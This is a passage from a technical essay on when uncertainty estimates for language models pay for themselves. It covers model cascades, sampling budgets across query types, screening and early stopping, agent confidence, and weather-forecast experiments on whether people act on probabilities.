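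Bouchard fixes the budget and averages over all budgets from the cheapest model's cost to the most accurate model's, while Zellinger and Thomson let the deployer spend more whenever this prevents enough errors. A deployer whose errors are expensive will usually be at the top of Bouchard's range, where it can afford the most accurate model for every query. Cascades are most useful to a deployer whose budget is fixed or whose errors cost little.

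Bouchard also finds a weakness in cascades that the 2025 experiments could hardly reveal. Averaged over all possible values of p, a two-model cascade's gain in accuracy over passing queries on at random is

e(small) × (1 − e(small)) × (A(small) − ½) − e(large) × (1 − e(large)) × (A(large) − ½)

A(small) and A(large) are the AUROCs of the same confidence score for predicting the small and large models' errors, respectively. If the small model gets 30% wrong, the large one gets 10% wrong and A(small) is 0.8, the gain is 6.3 points when the score doesn't predict the large model's errors at all (A(large) = 0.5). The gain drops to 3.6 points when A(large) is also 0.8.

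In simulations, Bouchard held the AUROC for the small model's errors at 0.9 and made the scores depend increasingly on how difficult a question was for all the models. On MATH, the gain over random selection fell from 3.9 points to −1.1 because the small model was forwarding questions that later models also got wrong. Zellinger and Thomson could treat such errors as negligible because Qwen3 made so few. On harder tasks, a deployer should measure how often the large model corrects the small model's answers to forwarded questions, as well as how often those answers were wrong.

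Cascades also save more at current prices. In 2025, Llama 3.1 405B cost more per token than Qwen3 and was cheaper per question only because it wrote much less. OpenAI now charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra and $10 for the smaller GPT-6 Sol. If both models use 10,000 tokens per answer, a cascade that starts with Sol and passes 20% of queries on to Astra costs 20 cents per query, compared with 50 cents for Astra alone. If an error costs $20, the cascade is better as long as it makes fewer than 1.5 additional errors per 100 queries. At the 2025 prices, passing on 20% would have saved only 0.4 cents per query, enough to offset one additional error in 5,000 queries.

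Choosing between reasoning and non-reasoning models is now largely a matter of choosing a setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Claude Fable 5.1 at 65 points on its Intelligence Index for $2.72 a task at the second-highest setting, and at 66 points for $3.76 at the highest. If one point meant one more success in 100 tasks, the highest setting would pay for itself only when a failure cost more than $104. This figure is rough because the index combines several tests, but it is thousands of times the 2 cents at which Qwen3 overtook Llama 3.1 405B.

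Zellinger and Thomson recommend that deployers normally use the most powerful model available, because computing costs are small next to the cost of errors. This still holds for a law firm or a hospital, but no longer automatically for a shop whose errors cost $20 each. The shop should compare the extra price of each stronger model with the cost of the errors it prevents. It should also compare suppliers, since GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1's score at about 40% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis.

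### Several networks or one larger one

Developers who train their own networks have a similar choice between an ensemble and one larger network. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) found that a single larger network could match an ensemble's accuracy, its uncertainty estimates and its performance on unfamiliar data. Disagreement among the members did not meaningfully improve the uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data. The ensembles gave better estimates mainly because they were better models, and a larger network improved in the same way.

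Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020), in *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, held the total number of parameters constant and usually found that several thin networks did better than one wide one. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, an ensemble of sixteen thin networks classified 82.52% of images correctly and one wide network 80.6%, so the ensemble made about a tenth fewer errors. Parameters and arithmetic grow at nearly the same rate with width in these networks, so the two options also need roughly equal computing, although sixteen small networks may use the hardware less efficiently.

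The two results are compatible because they hold different things equal, as can also happen when weather models are compared on number of members and grid spacing. Abe and colleagues show that a large enough network can do what an ensemble does, but they don't require the two to use the same amount of computing. Chirkova and colleagues show that with fixed memory, splitting a sufficiently large network can improve accuracy, and the disagreement among the parts is then available without extra memory. Neither study tested language models, and few deployers could train several large ones anyway.

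### Estimates for the strongest model

An uncertainty estimate can still pay for itself alongside the strongest model if the model makes errors and someone can act on a warning. Even leading models still make errors. In Anthropic's comparison of leading models on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, at 53.9%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%.

*Fail Fast, or Ask* describes a warning that takes no additional computing. Reasoning models tend to write more when they are likely to be wrong, so Zellinger and Thomson sent the questions with the longest reasoning to a human expert. Sending 7.5% of questions to the expert cut Qwen3's error rate on the rest from about 3% to 1%. Out of 1,000 questions, the expert would receive 75, and Qwen3 would have answered about 19 of those, or a quarter, incorrectly.

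If the expert charged $20 a question, it would be best to check only the flagged answers when an error cost between about $80 and $2,000. Below that range no answers would be worth checking, and above it all of them would be. The same policy raised accuracy by about two points with DeepSeek R1 but didn't improve it with o3, where long reasoning was a much weaker sign of error. A deployer using o3 would need another uncertainty estimate or have to check all of its answers or none.

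*Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making* combines uncertainty estimates with a stronger model. A base model answers first, a larger model takes over when confidence is low, and a human expert receives the cases that neither model should decide.

Zellinger and Thomson assume that the expert answers instantly and is always right. They point out that a real expert's accuracy matters most on difficult questions, since those are the ones the expert will see. Qwen3 was wrong on about a quarter of the questions it passed to the expert, so an expert who also got a quarter of them wrong would not reduce errors.

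## How should a deployer divide its spending among types of query?

A deployer should buy more samples for a type of query until the next one would cost more than it saves. If its budget is too small for that, it should spend each dollar where it saves the most. Either way, casual questions may get no extra samples while queries about contracts get eight, even if the model is equally unsure about both.

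### The allocation rule

Suppose type i accounts for n_i queries a day, and k_i extra samples save an average of S_i(k_i) dollars on each, after paying for reviews and other action. If each sample costs c, the deployer's daily gain is

sum over types of n_i × [S_i(k_i) − c × k_i]

With no limit on spending, the deployer can choose k_i separately for each type. It should buy the next sample as long as

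S_i(k_i + 1) − S_i(k_i) > c

The number of queries n_i does not appear in this condition, so a type's share of the traffic does not affect how much to spend per query.

Consider an invented day on which two extra samples cost 2 cents and eight cost 8 cents.

| Type | Queries | Saving per query, 2 samples | Saving per query, 8 samples | Net gain, 2 samples | Net gain, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
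| Casual | 100,000 | $0.001 | $0.0015 | −$1,900 | −$7,850 |
| Support | 10,000 | $0.40 | $0.44 | $3,800 | $3,600 |
| Contracts | 500 | $3.00 | $4.50 | $1,490 | $2,210 |
| All | 110,500 | | | $3,390 | −$2,040 |

The best plan is to draw no samples for casual queries, two for support queries and eight for contract queries, which nets $6,010 and costs only $240 in computing. Drawing two samples for every query nets $3,390, and drawing eight for every query loses $2,040. Going from two samples to eight costs another 6 cents per query. The increase saves another $1.50 on a contract query but only 4 cents on a support query.

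Under a fixed budget, the saving from the last dollar should be about the same for every type that gets samples. If a dollar saved more on contracts than on support, moving it to contracts would raise the total. The options on the invented day rank as follows:

| Purchase | Saving per dollar | Cost for the whole type |
|---|---|---|
| First two samples, contracts | $150 | $10 |
| Six more, contracts | $25 | $30 |
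| First two, support | $20 | $200 |
| Six more, support | $0.67 | $600 |
| First two, casual | $0.05 | $2,000 |

With $140 to spend, the deployer should buy eight samples for every contract and two for half of the support queries. Each further dollar would still save $20, which is a good reason to raise the budget to $240. Beyond $240, the best remaining purchase saves less than it costs.

Nguyen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, restates a proof that this method gives the best possible division when each further sample helps less than the one before. Nguyen's aim is to maximise the number of questions that at least one sample answers correctly. If a sample is right with probability p, then after m samples the next one raises the chance of success by

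p × (1 − p)^m

After two samples, the next one adds 0.9 percentage points for a question with p = 0.9, 12.5 points at p = 0.5 and 4.5 points at p = 0.05. An extra sample therefore helps more on a question of medium difficulty than on the hardest ones, which the model will probably get wrong again. Nguyen counts all questions equally, but a deployer should multiply each gain by the value of a right answer. The question with p = 0.9 should get the next sample before the one with p = 0.5 if a right answer to it is worth at least 14 times as much.

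Deciding on samples one at a time can fail when an estimate from a few samples is useless but one from more samples is valuable, as with the customs broker's flags. The deployer should then compare total numbers of samples, such as zero, two and eight. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets up the problem this way, with one level of computing for each query and a shared budget. It warns that the expected gains can change over time and that errors in checking answers can distort them.

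### When the deployer doesn't know the stakes

A deployer rarely knows what an error would cost a particular user, but it usually knows which product a query came from, and it can ask users what they need the answer for. Sorting queries this way is easy, but it misses important questions that arrive among casual ones. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 casual queries are really about contracts. The average saving from eight samples on casual queries rises from 0.15 cents to 0.6 cents, still far below the 8 cents the samples cost. The deployer is right not to buy samples for the whole group, but it forgoes $442 of net savings on those 100 queries. A button for marking a question as important could recover much of that.

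The deployer can also sell estimates and let users decide. If it charges 2 cents for two samples and 8 cents for eight, contract users gain most from buying eight, support users from buying two and casual users from buying none. These choices match the $6,010 plan, and the deployer doesn't need to know how much each user has at stake. On these figures, users would make the same choices until the markup reached 20 times cost, at which point support users would stop buying.

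Charging users separately for uncertainty estimates works only if they know roughly how much an error would harm them and how much the estimate would help. It also fails when someone else bears the loss. A clinic that pays for each estimate may buy too few if its patients suffer most of the harm, so a deployer that cares about the patients should include the estimate in the basic price.

### Screening before sampling

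Another option is to run a cheap check on every query and sample only the doubtful ones. Let S be the saving from sampling a query and c the cost of the samples. If screening costs s, selects a share f of queries and keeps a share r of the saving, the net gain per query is

r × S − s − f × c

The next table assumes a free screen, such as one that uses the probabilities of the tokens in the first answer. The screen selects 30% of queries and keeps 90% of the saving from two extra samples.

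| Saving from sampling | Sample everything | Sample after screening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents (casual) | −1.9 cents | −0.5 cents |
| 3 cents | 1.0 cents | 2.1 cents |
| 40 cents (support) | 38.0 cents | 35.4 cents |
| $3.00 (contracts) | $2.98 | $2.69 |

Screening is most useful when sampling saves about as much as it costs. On a support query, this screen avoids 1.4 cents of computing but gives up 4 cents of savings, so the deployer should sample every support query. Sampling casual queries loses money even with screening, unless the screen is much more selective.

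Screening can also prevent errors, since a majority vote sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, measured this on mathematics problems with two very small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. Voting among five samples turned a right first answer into a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of problems. In one of eight tests, voting spoiled more answers than it corrected, and accuracy was 3 percentage points lower than with a single answer.

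Yang and colleagues then used signals from the first answer, such as the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens, to decide when to sample. This skipped 45% to 99% of the sampling and cut computing by 36% to 79%, while keeping about 98% of the accuracy of always sampling. That last figure is uncertain and less impressive than it looks, because for one version of Qwen, never sampling would have kept 97%. The models were right on only 15% to 36% of the problems even with voting, so the results are weak evidence about a deployer whose model is right 95% of the time.

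When a model reasons at length, a system can check whether the answer has settled before the model finishes writing. *Concise-9B* (2026) records the model's provisional answer at several points in its reasoning. If the last two provisional answers match the final one, the system accepts it. Otherwise it draws a second answer, and a third if the first two disagree. This method used about half the tokens of always taking a majority of three, and gave 1,979 correct answers compared with 1,983. In another test with longer answers, it used 44% of the tokens and gave 975 correct answers compared with 984.

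All of these screens miss confident errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and 20 of the 50 look as certain as the right ones. A screen that selects the 200 most doubtful answers can catch at most the other 30 errors. The remaining 800 answers contain at least 20 errors, or 2.5%. That is far too many for the customs broker, who would still have to review every answer.

Agreement between two samples is a weak screen for the same reason. If a model gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time, two samples will both give it 49% of the time. Nguyen's method treats matching answers as certain to be right and never samples those questions again. More samples won't expose an error that the model nearly always repeats, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that the extra votes can make the system more confident in the wrong answer.

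A deployer can find out how much its screen misses by fully checking a small random share of the answers that pass. Otherwise, it has labels only for doubtful answers and may never notice the confident errors.

### Stopping when the action is settled

Adaptive sampling draws answers one at a time or in small batches and stops once more are unlikely to change the result. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a common rule, which Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023. If the leading answer has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, the chance that the leader would stay ahead with unlimited sampling is

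P(θ > ½), where θ follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution

With a 95% threshold, sampling stops after four answers if they all agree, because the chance is then 96.9%. If one of the first four disagrees and the rest agree, sampling stops after seven.

*CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) also uses the confidence score of each answer. Averaged over five sets of reasoning questions, the method reduced the number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7 while keeping accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of that from always making 16 calls. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) lists some newer rules that can certify, with a chosen error rate, that an answer is the model's most common one, but that answer may still be wrong.

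Nguyen tested a version with a fixed total budget. Every question gets two samples, and the remaining samples go to questions on which the two disagree. At an average of four samples per question, accuracy across five models was 2.3 percentage points higher than with four samples for every question. At 16 samples the advantage had mostly disappeared. Aggarwal and colleagues' rule did slightly better on the two larger models, but the total number of samples it uses depends on how often it stops early. Nguyen's method suits a deployer that must keep to a budget and can wait for a second round of answers.

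These rules are designed to determine the model's answer, but a deployer also needs to decide what to do with it. Suppose a deployer takes up to ten samples and sends an answer without review if at least eight agree. It can stop sampling early without changing that decision, either when eight agree or when three differ from the most common answer, since no answer can then reach eight.

The shop can save more by accepting a small chance that it would have acted differently. It should continue only while

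chance that more samples change the action × average saving when they do > cost of the samples

For example, suppose an answer is due for a $2 review, and six more samples at a cent each might lower its risk of error to 5%. If an error costs $20, sending the answer without review would then cost $1 on average, saving $1. The samples cost 6 cents in total, so they are worth buying if the chance of that result is above 6%.

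### Early abstention and calibrated routing

The same reasoning applies to a cascade, which can waste money by sending a query to an expensive model that will then abstain. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) let the small model abstain for the whole cascade. The small model returns its answer if its confidence is high, passes the query on if its confidence is middling, and abstains if its confidence is very low.

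Averaged over six sets of questions, early abstention cut computing costs by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%, but raised abstentions by 4.1%. Zellinger and colleagues combined all three into one measure of loss, averaged over many possible weightings. Early abstention lowered this loss by only 2.2%, and the results for the six sets ranged from 2% worse to 7.3% better. The gains were largest when computing was weighted heavily and abstentions lightly. The models were from 2024, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o.

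In an example from the same paper, the large model abstains on 30% of queries. The small model identifies a fifth of these in advance, or 6% of all queries, but also abstains on another 1.5% that the large model would have answered. If the small model costs a tenth as much as the full cascade, computing costs fall by 6.75%. The deployer therefore saves 4.5 times the cascade's average computing cost per query for each needless abstention (6.75 / 1.5). At 2 cents a query, early abstention is worthwhile only if a needless abstention costs less than 9 cents, or somewhat more if some of the lost answers would have been wrong.

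In *UCCI*, Kotte (2026) tested a cascade on 75,000 search queries from a photo-management product. The models had to extract details such as the camera and lens from each query. Kotte used labelled examples to convert the small model's token probabilities into a calibrated chance of error, then sent queries whose chance of error was above a threshold to a model three times as expensive. Kotte reports a 31% saving over using the large model for every query.

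That figure omits some of the cost because Kotte's formula counts only the large model when a query is passed on to it. The small model must still process every query before the system can decide where to send it. The published costs imply that about 53% of queries were passed on, and counting both models for those queries reduces the saving to about 13%.

The cascade was also less accurate than the large model, with an F1 score, which penalises both missing and incorrect details, of 0.91 compared with 0.932. The corrected saving over all 75,000 queries is about 24 minutes on one H100 chip, or $1.20 at $3 an hour. If the lower score means about two more faulty results per 100 queries, the cascade is worthwhile only when a faulty result costs less than a tenth of a cent.

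The evidence is weak for Kotte's claim that most of the benefit comes from calibration. The calibration never reverses the order of the scores, so a well-chosen threshold on the raw scores would send almost the same queries to the large model. One competing method used the same raw scores and cost 5% more by Kotte's accounting, so the difference probably comes from how that method set its threshold.

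Calibration matters more when a deployer serves several types of query. If the large model has an error rate e and costs c per query, and an error costs L, the deployer should pass a query on when

chance of error > e + c/L

With e at 1% and c at 50 cents, the threshold is 51% when an error costs $1, 3.5% when it costs $20 and just over 1% when it costs $2,000. The deployer can apply these thresholds directly to calibrated probabilities, but a raw score would need a separate trial for each error cost. The formula assumes that the large model is as accurate on the queries it receives as it is on all queries. This was nearly true in Kotte's test, where the large model's F1 score was 0.928 on the queries it received and 0.932 overall, but in Bouchard's simulations a cascade performs worse when the same queries are hard for both models.

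The remaining errors in Kotte's cascade were concentrated in camera and lens names, where the small model was weakest. Kotte suggests that the small model may have appeared confident in some of these wrong answers, but did not test this. A deployer that finds errors concentrated in one type of query could send every query of that type to the large model, regardless of the small model's confidence.

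### Estimates for agents

An agent takes many actions to complete a task, so a deployer has to decide how much to sample at each step. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had web-browsing agents propose several actions at each step and take the most popular one. On WebArena-Lite (165 tasks), five proposals per step raised the success rate from 38.8% to 42.4%, and 20 raised it only to 43.0%. On Online-Mind2Web, which has longer tasks, success fell from 22.6% with one proposal to 15.1% with 20. Lee and colleagues suspect that similar actions worded differently split the vote.

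Adding computing only at contentious steps worked better. The agent still made five proposals at each step, but when the votes were divided, another call to the model compared the proposals and chose one. With the best threshold for triggering that call on each set of tasks, the success rate was 47.9% on WebArena-Lite and 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web. Averaged over all the thresholds tried on WebArena-Lite, it was 45.6%.

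Using the extra call at every step could hurt performance. Tasks in which it overruled a near-unanimous vote succeeded 35.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the others. But harder tasks may have had more of these steps, which could explain some of the difference.

Even selective sampling takes a lot of computing. On WebArena-Lite, generating one proposal per step used 96,000 tokens per task, while the selective method used about 400,000. At $1 per million tokens and a success rate of 45.6%, each additional completed task would cost about $4.50. Simple voting among five proposals would cost about $10, so neither method would pay for itself on tasks worth $1.

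It is also hard to estimate a whole task's chance of success from confidence in its separate steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 25% chance that both succeed, which can be wrong even when the probability for each step is perfectly calibrated. If the same coin toss makes both steps succeed or fail together, the true chance is 50%. If heads makes only the first succeed and tails only the second, it is zero.

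In experiments with four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that an agent's stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task. A deployer should therefore test whether any confidence score predicts success better than the step number, and check the score's calibration separately for early and late steps.

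Lin and colleagues recommend judging an intervention by how much it would change the outcome. The best time to spend money may therefore not be when the risk of failure is highest. Suppose two purchasing tasks each have a 30% chance of failing, at a loss of $20. In one, the agent has not yet paid, and asking the user a question would lower the risk to 10%, which is worth $4. In the other, the agent has already paid, and the same question would lower the risk only to 29%, which is worth 20 cents. This approach usually favours checks before payments, deletions and other steps that an agent cannot undo.

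### Measuring only where the decision could change

The savings in these calculations are estimates, and making the estimates more accurate costs money. In *Which LLM for Which Work?*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) propose a test of whether better measurements could change which model a company assigns to each kind of work.

The company starts with an estimated quality score for each model on each kind of work, and a range of possible error around each score. It finds the best assignment of models to work that fits its budget. Within those ranges, it then lowers each chosen model's score on its assigned work as far as possible, raises all the other scores as far as possible, and solves the problem again. If the original assignment is still the best, no scores within the ranges would change it, and the company can stop measuring. If a different assignment is now the best, the company should measure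 the scores for the work that the two assignments give to different models.

For example, suppose a company handles equal numbers of support and contract queries and can afford the large model for only one of them.

| Estimated quality | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Using the large model for contracts gives a total of 1.75, and using it for support gives 1.68, a gap of 0.07. If each score could be off by 0.01, the gap could shrink by at most 0.04, so contracts would still be the better choice. If each could be off by 0.02, the gap could shrink by as much as 0.08, which would reverse the decision.

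If a grader overrates both models equally on contracts, the assignment stays the same. Errors are harmful when they raise one model's score relative to another's, and measuring more queries with the same biased grader won't remove them. Random trials correct a different bias, which arises when a cheap model looks good because it received the easier queries.

Khosravi and Huo applied the test to 210 cases from a benchmark for choosing among language models. When they allowed for the grading error they had measured in real data, the test settled only one case. They measured that error, a typical range of 0.128, in a log of video recommendations that used clicks as a proxy for likes, so the figure may not suit a company that grades answers to contract questions. With a range of 0.02, the test settled 21 of 30 cases when the budget was 25% above the minimum, but none when the budget was eight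 times the minimum. A larger budget makes more assignments affordable, so more of them come close to the best one.

They also estimated the potential value of better information on 150 paid software tasks. Choosing models by their measured quality earned about $1,000 more than using the best single model for every task. Knowing in advance which model would succeed at each task would have earned another $35,000. That is an upper limit on the benefit, because no practical measurement could predict every outcome.

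The deployer on the invented day can apply the same test to its estimated savings. Two samples for casual queries would be worth buying only if they saved 20 times as much as estimated. Eight samples for contracts would still be better than two unless the extra saving were less than 6 cents, rather than the estimated $1.50. But for support queries, the six additional samples cost 6 cents and save an estimated 4, so a small error in that estimate could reverse the decision. If they saved 8 cents, buying them would gain $200 a day.

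To find out, the deployer could take eight samples on 20,000 support queries, at an extra cost of $1,200, and check only the answers where eight samples led to a different action than two. If that happened on 2% of queries and each check cost $2, the checks would add $800, for a total of $2,000. If there is a 10% chance that the six extra samples save 8 cents, the expected gain is $20 a day, so the trial would take 100 days to pay for itself.

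## Do people act on the uncertainty they are given?

Most of the values calculated so far are potential values, which assume that users act exactly when the probability exceeds their cost-loss ratio. Realised value is what people save through the decisions they actually make. In paid experiments, people made better decisions when a weather forecast included probabilities, but they achieved only part of the potential saving. Confidence scores on AI answers change how much people trust them, but in most trials the scores haven't improved decisions.

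### Games with real money

In *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information* (2006), Roulston, Bolton and colleagues had 51 students run an imaginary road-salting company. Salting cost 1,000 tokens a night, and failing to salt before a frost cost 2,000 to 10,000, depending on the day of the week. The students played three games of 30 nights and received a dollar for every 1,000 tokens they had left in one game chosen at random. Everyone saw the same temperature forecasts. One group knew only that the forecasts were off by about 2°F on average, a second group saw the typical error for each night, and a third group saw both that error and the chance of frost.

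| Information beyond the forecast | Expected profit per game | Actual profit per game |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 14,180 | 14,530 |
| Each night's typical error | 15,590 | 14,530 |
| Each night's typical error and the chance of frost | 15,840 | 14,690 |

Expected profit, the average that each student's choices would earn given the true probabilities, is a better measure than actual profit, which depends on a single set of 90 temperatures. Knowing each night's error raised expected profit by 1,410 tokens a game, or 47 a night, about 5% of the price of salting. It also cut the variance of profit by 31%. Adding the chance of frost brought no significant further gain.

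The benefit was largest in the first game. On six nights of that game, a player following the cost-loss rule would have acted differently from one who salted whenever the forecast was within 2°F of freezing. The same was true of only two nights in the second game and three in the third. Real forecasts would probably help less than those in the games, where the probabilities were perfectly calibrated because a computer drew each temperature from the stated distribution.

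Susan Joslyn's group at the University of Washington adapted the game. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) concluded in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* that uncertainty estimates improve decisions. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes a series of these experiments. In one, 304 students each decided 120 times whether to salt. Salting cost $1,000 in game money and an unsalted frost cost $6,000, so the threshold for salting was a 17% chance of frost. The table gives the average expected expense per night for students who began with the more accurate forecasts.

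| Information given | More accurate forecasts | Less accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $1,064 | $1,521 |
| Temperature and advice to salt or not | $1,051 | $1,459 |
| Temperature and chance of frost ("20%") | $1,015 | $1,355 |
| Temperature and frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this") | $1,013 | $1,320 |
| Best possible decisions | $924 | $1,000 |

Students given probabilities or frequencies closed about a third of the gap between the temperature-only group and the best possible decisions. But every group spent more on average than the $1,000 a night that salting every night would have cost, so the realised value was negative by that standard. This may be partly because the prize scheme rewarded gambling, since it paid students only for money beyond what salting every night would have left them. The students also had no record of how often it froze. Among those who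 began with the less accurate forecasts, the kind of information made no significant difference.

Few students followed the cost-loss rule. Only 2 of the 155 who received probabilities or frequencies reported comparing the cost of salting with the penalty. Those who reported a percentage threshold gave an average of 31%, nearly twice the correct figure. When the chance of frost was between 17% and 23%, students who saw percentages left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only a temperature.

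These mistakes cost little, because leaving the roads unsalted at a 20% chance of frost costs $1,200 on average, compared with $1,000 for salting them. At a 50% chance, leaving them unsalted costs $3,000. Students given probabilities did better overall because they salted less on the safest nights and more on the riskiest. The same failure to act on low probabilities would do more harm to a raisin producer, who needs to act on a 3% chance of rain.

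Advice alone brought no significant improvement, although it was based on the right threshold every night. Students followed it for an average of three nights before abandoning it. In a second experiment, LeClerc explained the arithmetic behind the advice to some students and its long-run benefit to others, but neither explanation helped significantly. In a third, giving students the chance of frost along with the advice lowered their average expense to $1,034, compared with $1,121 when they were given only a temperature.

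Ramos, van Andel and Pappenberger (2013), in *Do probabilistic forecasts lead to better decisions?*, ran a flood game with 98 people at a scientific conference, including forecasters and researchers. Opening a gate to protect a town cost 2,000 tokens, and a flood with the gate closed cost 7,000. In the first game, players saw six forecasts with error ranges and flood probabilities. In the second, they saw the same six in a different order, four with no uncertainty information and two with only an error range. Of the 98 players, 72 ended the second game with less money than the first, and the average player ended with 3,000 fewer tokens.

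About half of that difference was luck. Ramos and colleagues report how many players opened the gate in five of the six cases. By the stated probabilities, those choices would have cost about 1,300 tokens more on average in the second game, mainly because of two forecasts just below flood level with small errors. Over 90% of players left the gate closed when they were given the probabilities of a flood (10% and 13%), but most opened it unnecessarily when they weren't. The order of play may also have mattered, because the second game began with a flood, which could have made players more cautious.

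### Evidence from outside the laboratory

LeClerc also collects figures on how people respond to real warnings. About 40% of residents stayed despite mandatory evacuation orders for Hurricane Ike in 2008, and only a third of those interviewed in New York's lowest-lying zone left before Hurricane Sandy in 2012. These people received orders, which are more like the advice in the salting game than like probabilities. Some may have had no transport or nowhere to go, so we can't tell from these figures how many would have responded to a better forecast.

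Evidence on realised savings is scarcer. Crochemore, Ramos and colleagues (2016) note in *An Experiment on Risk-Based Decision-Making in Water Management Using Monthly Probabilistic Forecasts* that various studies assert the potential value of such forecasts, but few examine how people use them. *The economic value of weather forecasts* reviews 175 journal articles and 15 policy reports on agriculture, energy, transport and disaster management. Most of the studies use theoretical models, and experiments are the least common type. Estimated benefits span several orders of magnitude, even within one subsector.

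Some of that range must reflect real differences between users and services. But theoretical studies also tend to report significantly larger values than the others, as one would expect if their hypothetical users make fewer mistakes than real ones. A theoretical estimate for an airport or a flood-warning service is therefore better read as potential value, and a service whose estimated benefit is only twice its cost may well lose money in practice.

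### The price of an ignored warning

Suppose that users act on a share g of warnings and ignore the rest at random. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are then both multiplied by g. For a user who would never protect without a forecast, relative value falls in proportion:

realised V = g × V

The most this user should pay for the estimate falls by the same factor, while the computing bill stays the same. If the share is the same with the cheaper alternative b, the test of net benefit becomes

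g × [V(e) − V(b)] > K(e) − K(b)

The online shop's flags were worth 44 cents an answer when reviewers checked every flagged answer. If reviewers check only half, the flags are worth 22 cents, about the price of the nine extra samples in the contract example. A second answer from a language model was worth about 10 cents more to the shop than a stated confidence. If reviewers check 60% of the flagged answers, that difference falls to about 6 cents, which buys 1,600 output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra instead of the 2,600 that 10 cents buys.

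Ignored warnings are more harmful to a user who would otherwise protect every time. With r as the odds of the event divided by the odds that correspond to C/L, as before, the formula for this user is

realised V = 1 − r + g × (rH − F)

On the M62, salting only after a frost forecast saved £0.2 million over a winter compared with salting on all 77 nights. Frost was forecast for 35 of those nights and occurred on 29 of them. Ignoring one of these forecasts costs about £113,000 on average, net of the salt saved, so ignoring two would cancel the saving. A user like this must act on at least 95% of frost warnings to gain anything from the forecasts.

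People don't usually ignore warnings at random. If they mostly ignore the least likely ones, as the students who were given percentages did, they lose less than these formulas imply. If they ignore warnings when they are busy or tired, their losses could be close to those the formulas give.

The amount users offer to pay is also an unreliable measure of realised value. In *Willingness-to-pay for a probabilistic flood forecast*, Arnal, Ramos and colleagues (2016) found that players' bids for a forecast depended partly on how good they thought it was and how good they thought their own decisions had been. A deployer that sells uncertainty estimates could therefore lose customers even though the estimates help them, or keep customers who get no benefit.

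### False alarms and trust

A low warning threshold produces many false alarms even when it is right for the user. At a threshold of 17%, up to 83% of the warnings that just qualify will be false. If people then stop responding to warnings, a forecaster might do better to warn less often.

LeClerc tested this with 388 students in another version of the salting game, with a penalty of $5,000 and therefore a threshold of 20%. A simulated adviser recommended salting when the chance of frost was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. The share of its recommendations that proved unnecessary fell from 68% at the lowest of these thresholds to 64%, 60% and then 53% at the highest. Trust rose slightly as false alarms became rarer, from 2.3 to 2.8 on a six-point scale. But students followed the advice most closely at the 20% and 30% thresholds, and raising the adviser's threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly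 improve their decisions.

Adding the chance of frost to the advice worked better, lowering the average expense from $1,050 to $991 a night when the advice used the correct threshold. Salting every night would have cost $1,000 and the best possible decisions $920, so compared with always salting, these students saved about $9 a night of a possible $80. Including the probability takes no extra computing, because the adviser already needs it to apply the threshold.

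The test covered a fairly narrow range of false alarms, and students in a laboratory may be more patient than residents who have evacuated for nothing. But in field research that LeClerc cites, most people who had evacuated unnecessarily for a hurricane were willing to evacuate again.

The effect on trust can change which forecasting system is best. Suppose a harmful event occurs on 100 of 1,000 days and costs $1,000 each time nobody protects against it. One system catches more of these events than the other but gives more false alarms.

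| | Sensitive system | Selective system |
|---|---|---|
| Events with a warning | 90 | 70 |
| False alarms | 180 | 45 |
| Expense if protection costs $50 | $23,500 | $35,750 |
| Expense if protection costs $200 | $64,000 | $53,000 |
| Expense if protection costs $50 and users heed 60% (sensitive) or 80% (selective) of warnings | $54,100 | $48,600 |

When protection is cheap, the sensitive system is better as long as users heed every warning. But if its false alarms lead users to ignore 40% of its warnings, while they ignore only 20% of the selective system's, the selective system is better. The sensitive system would then also cost more than the $50,000 needed to protect every day.

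*Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* applies this kind of analysis to cities exposed to weather hazards. It compares ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution forecast with its AI system, AIFS. In some southern European cities, the physics-based forecast catches more events and is better when protection is cheap relative to the loss. AIFS gives fewer false alarms and is better when protection costs more.

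The framework also allows for compounding losses, as when a second flood hits a town that has not recovered from the first. Compounding makes missed events more expensive, which favours a sensitive system, while declining trust favours a selective one. A city would need its own records of damage and responses to estimate the two effects.

### Confidence scores on AI answers

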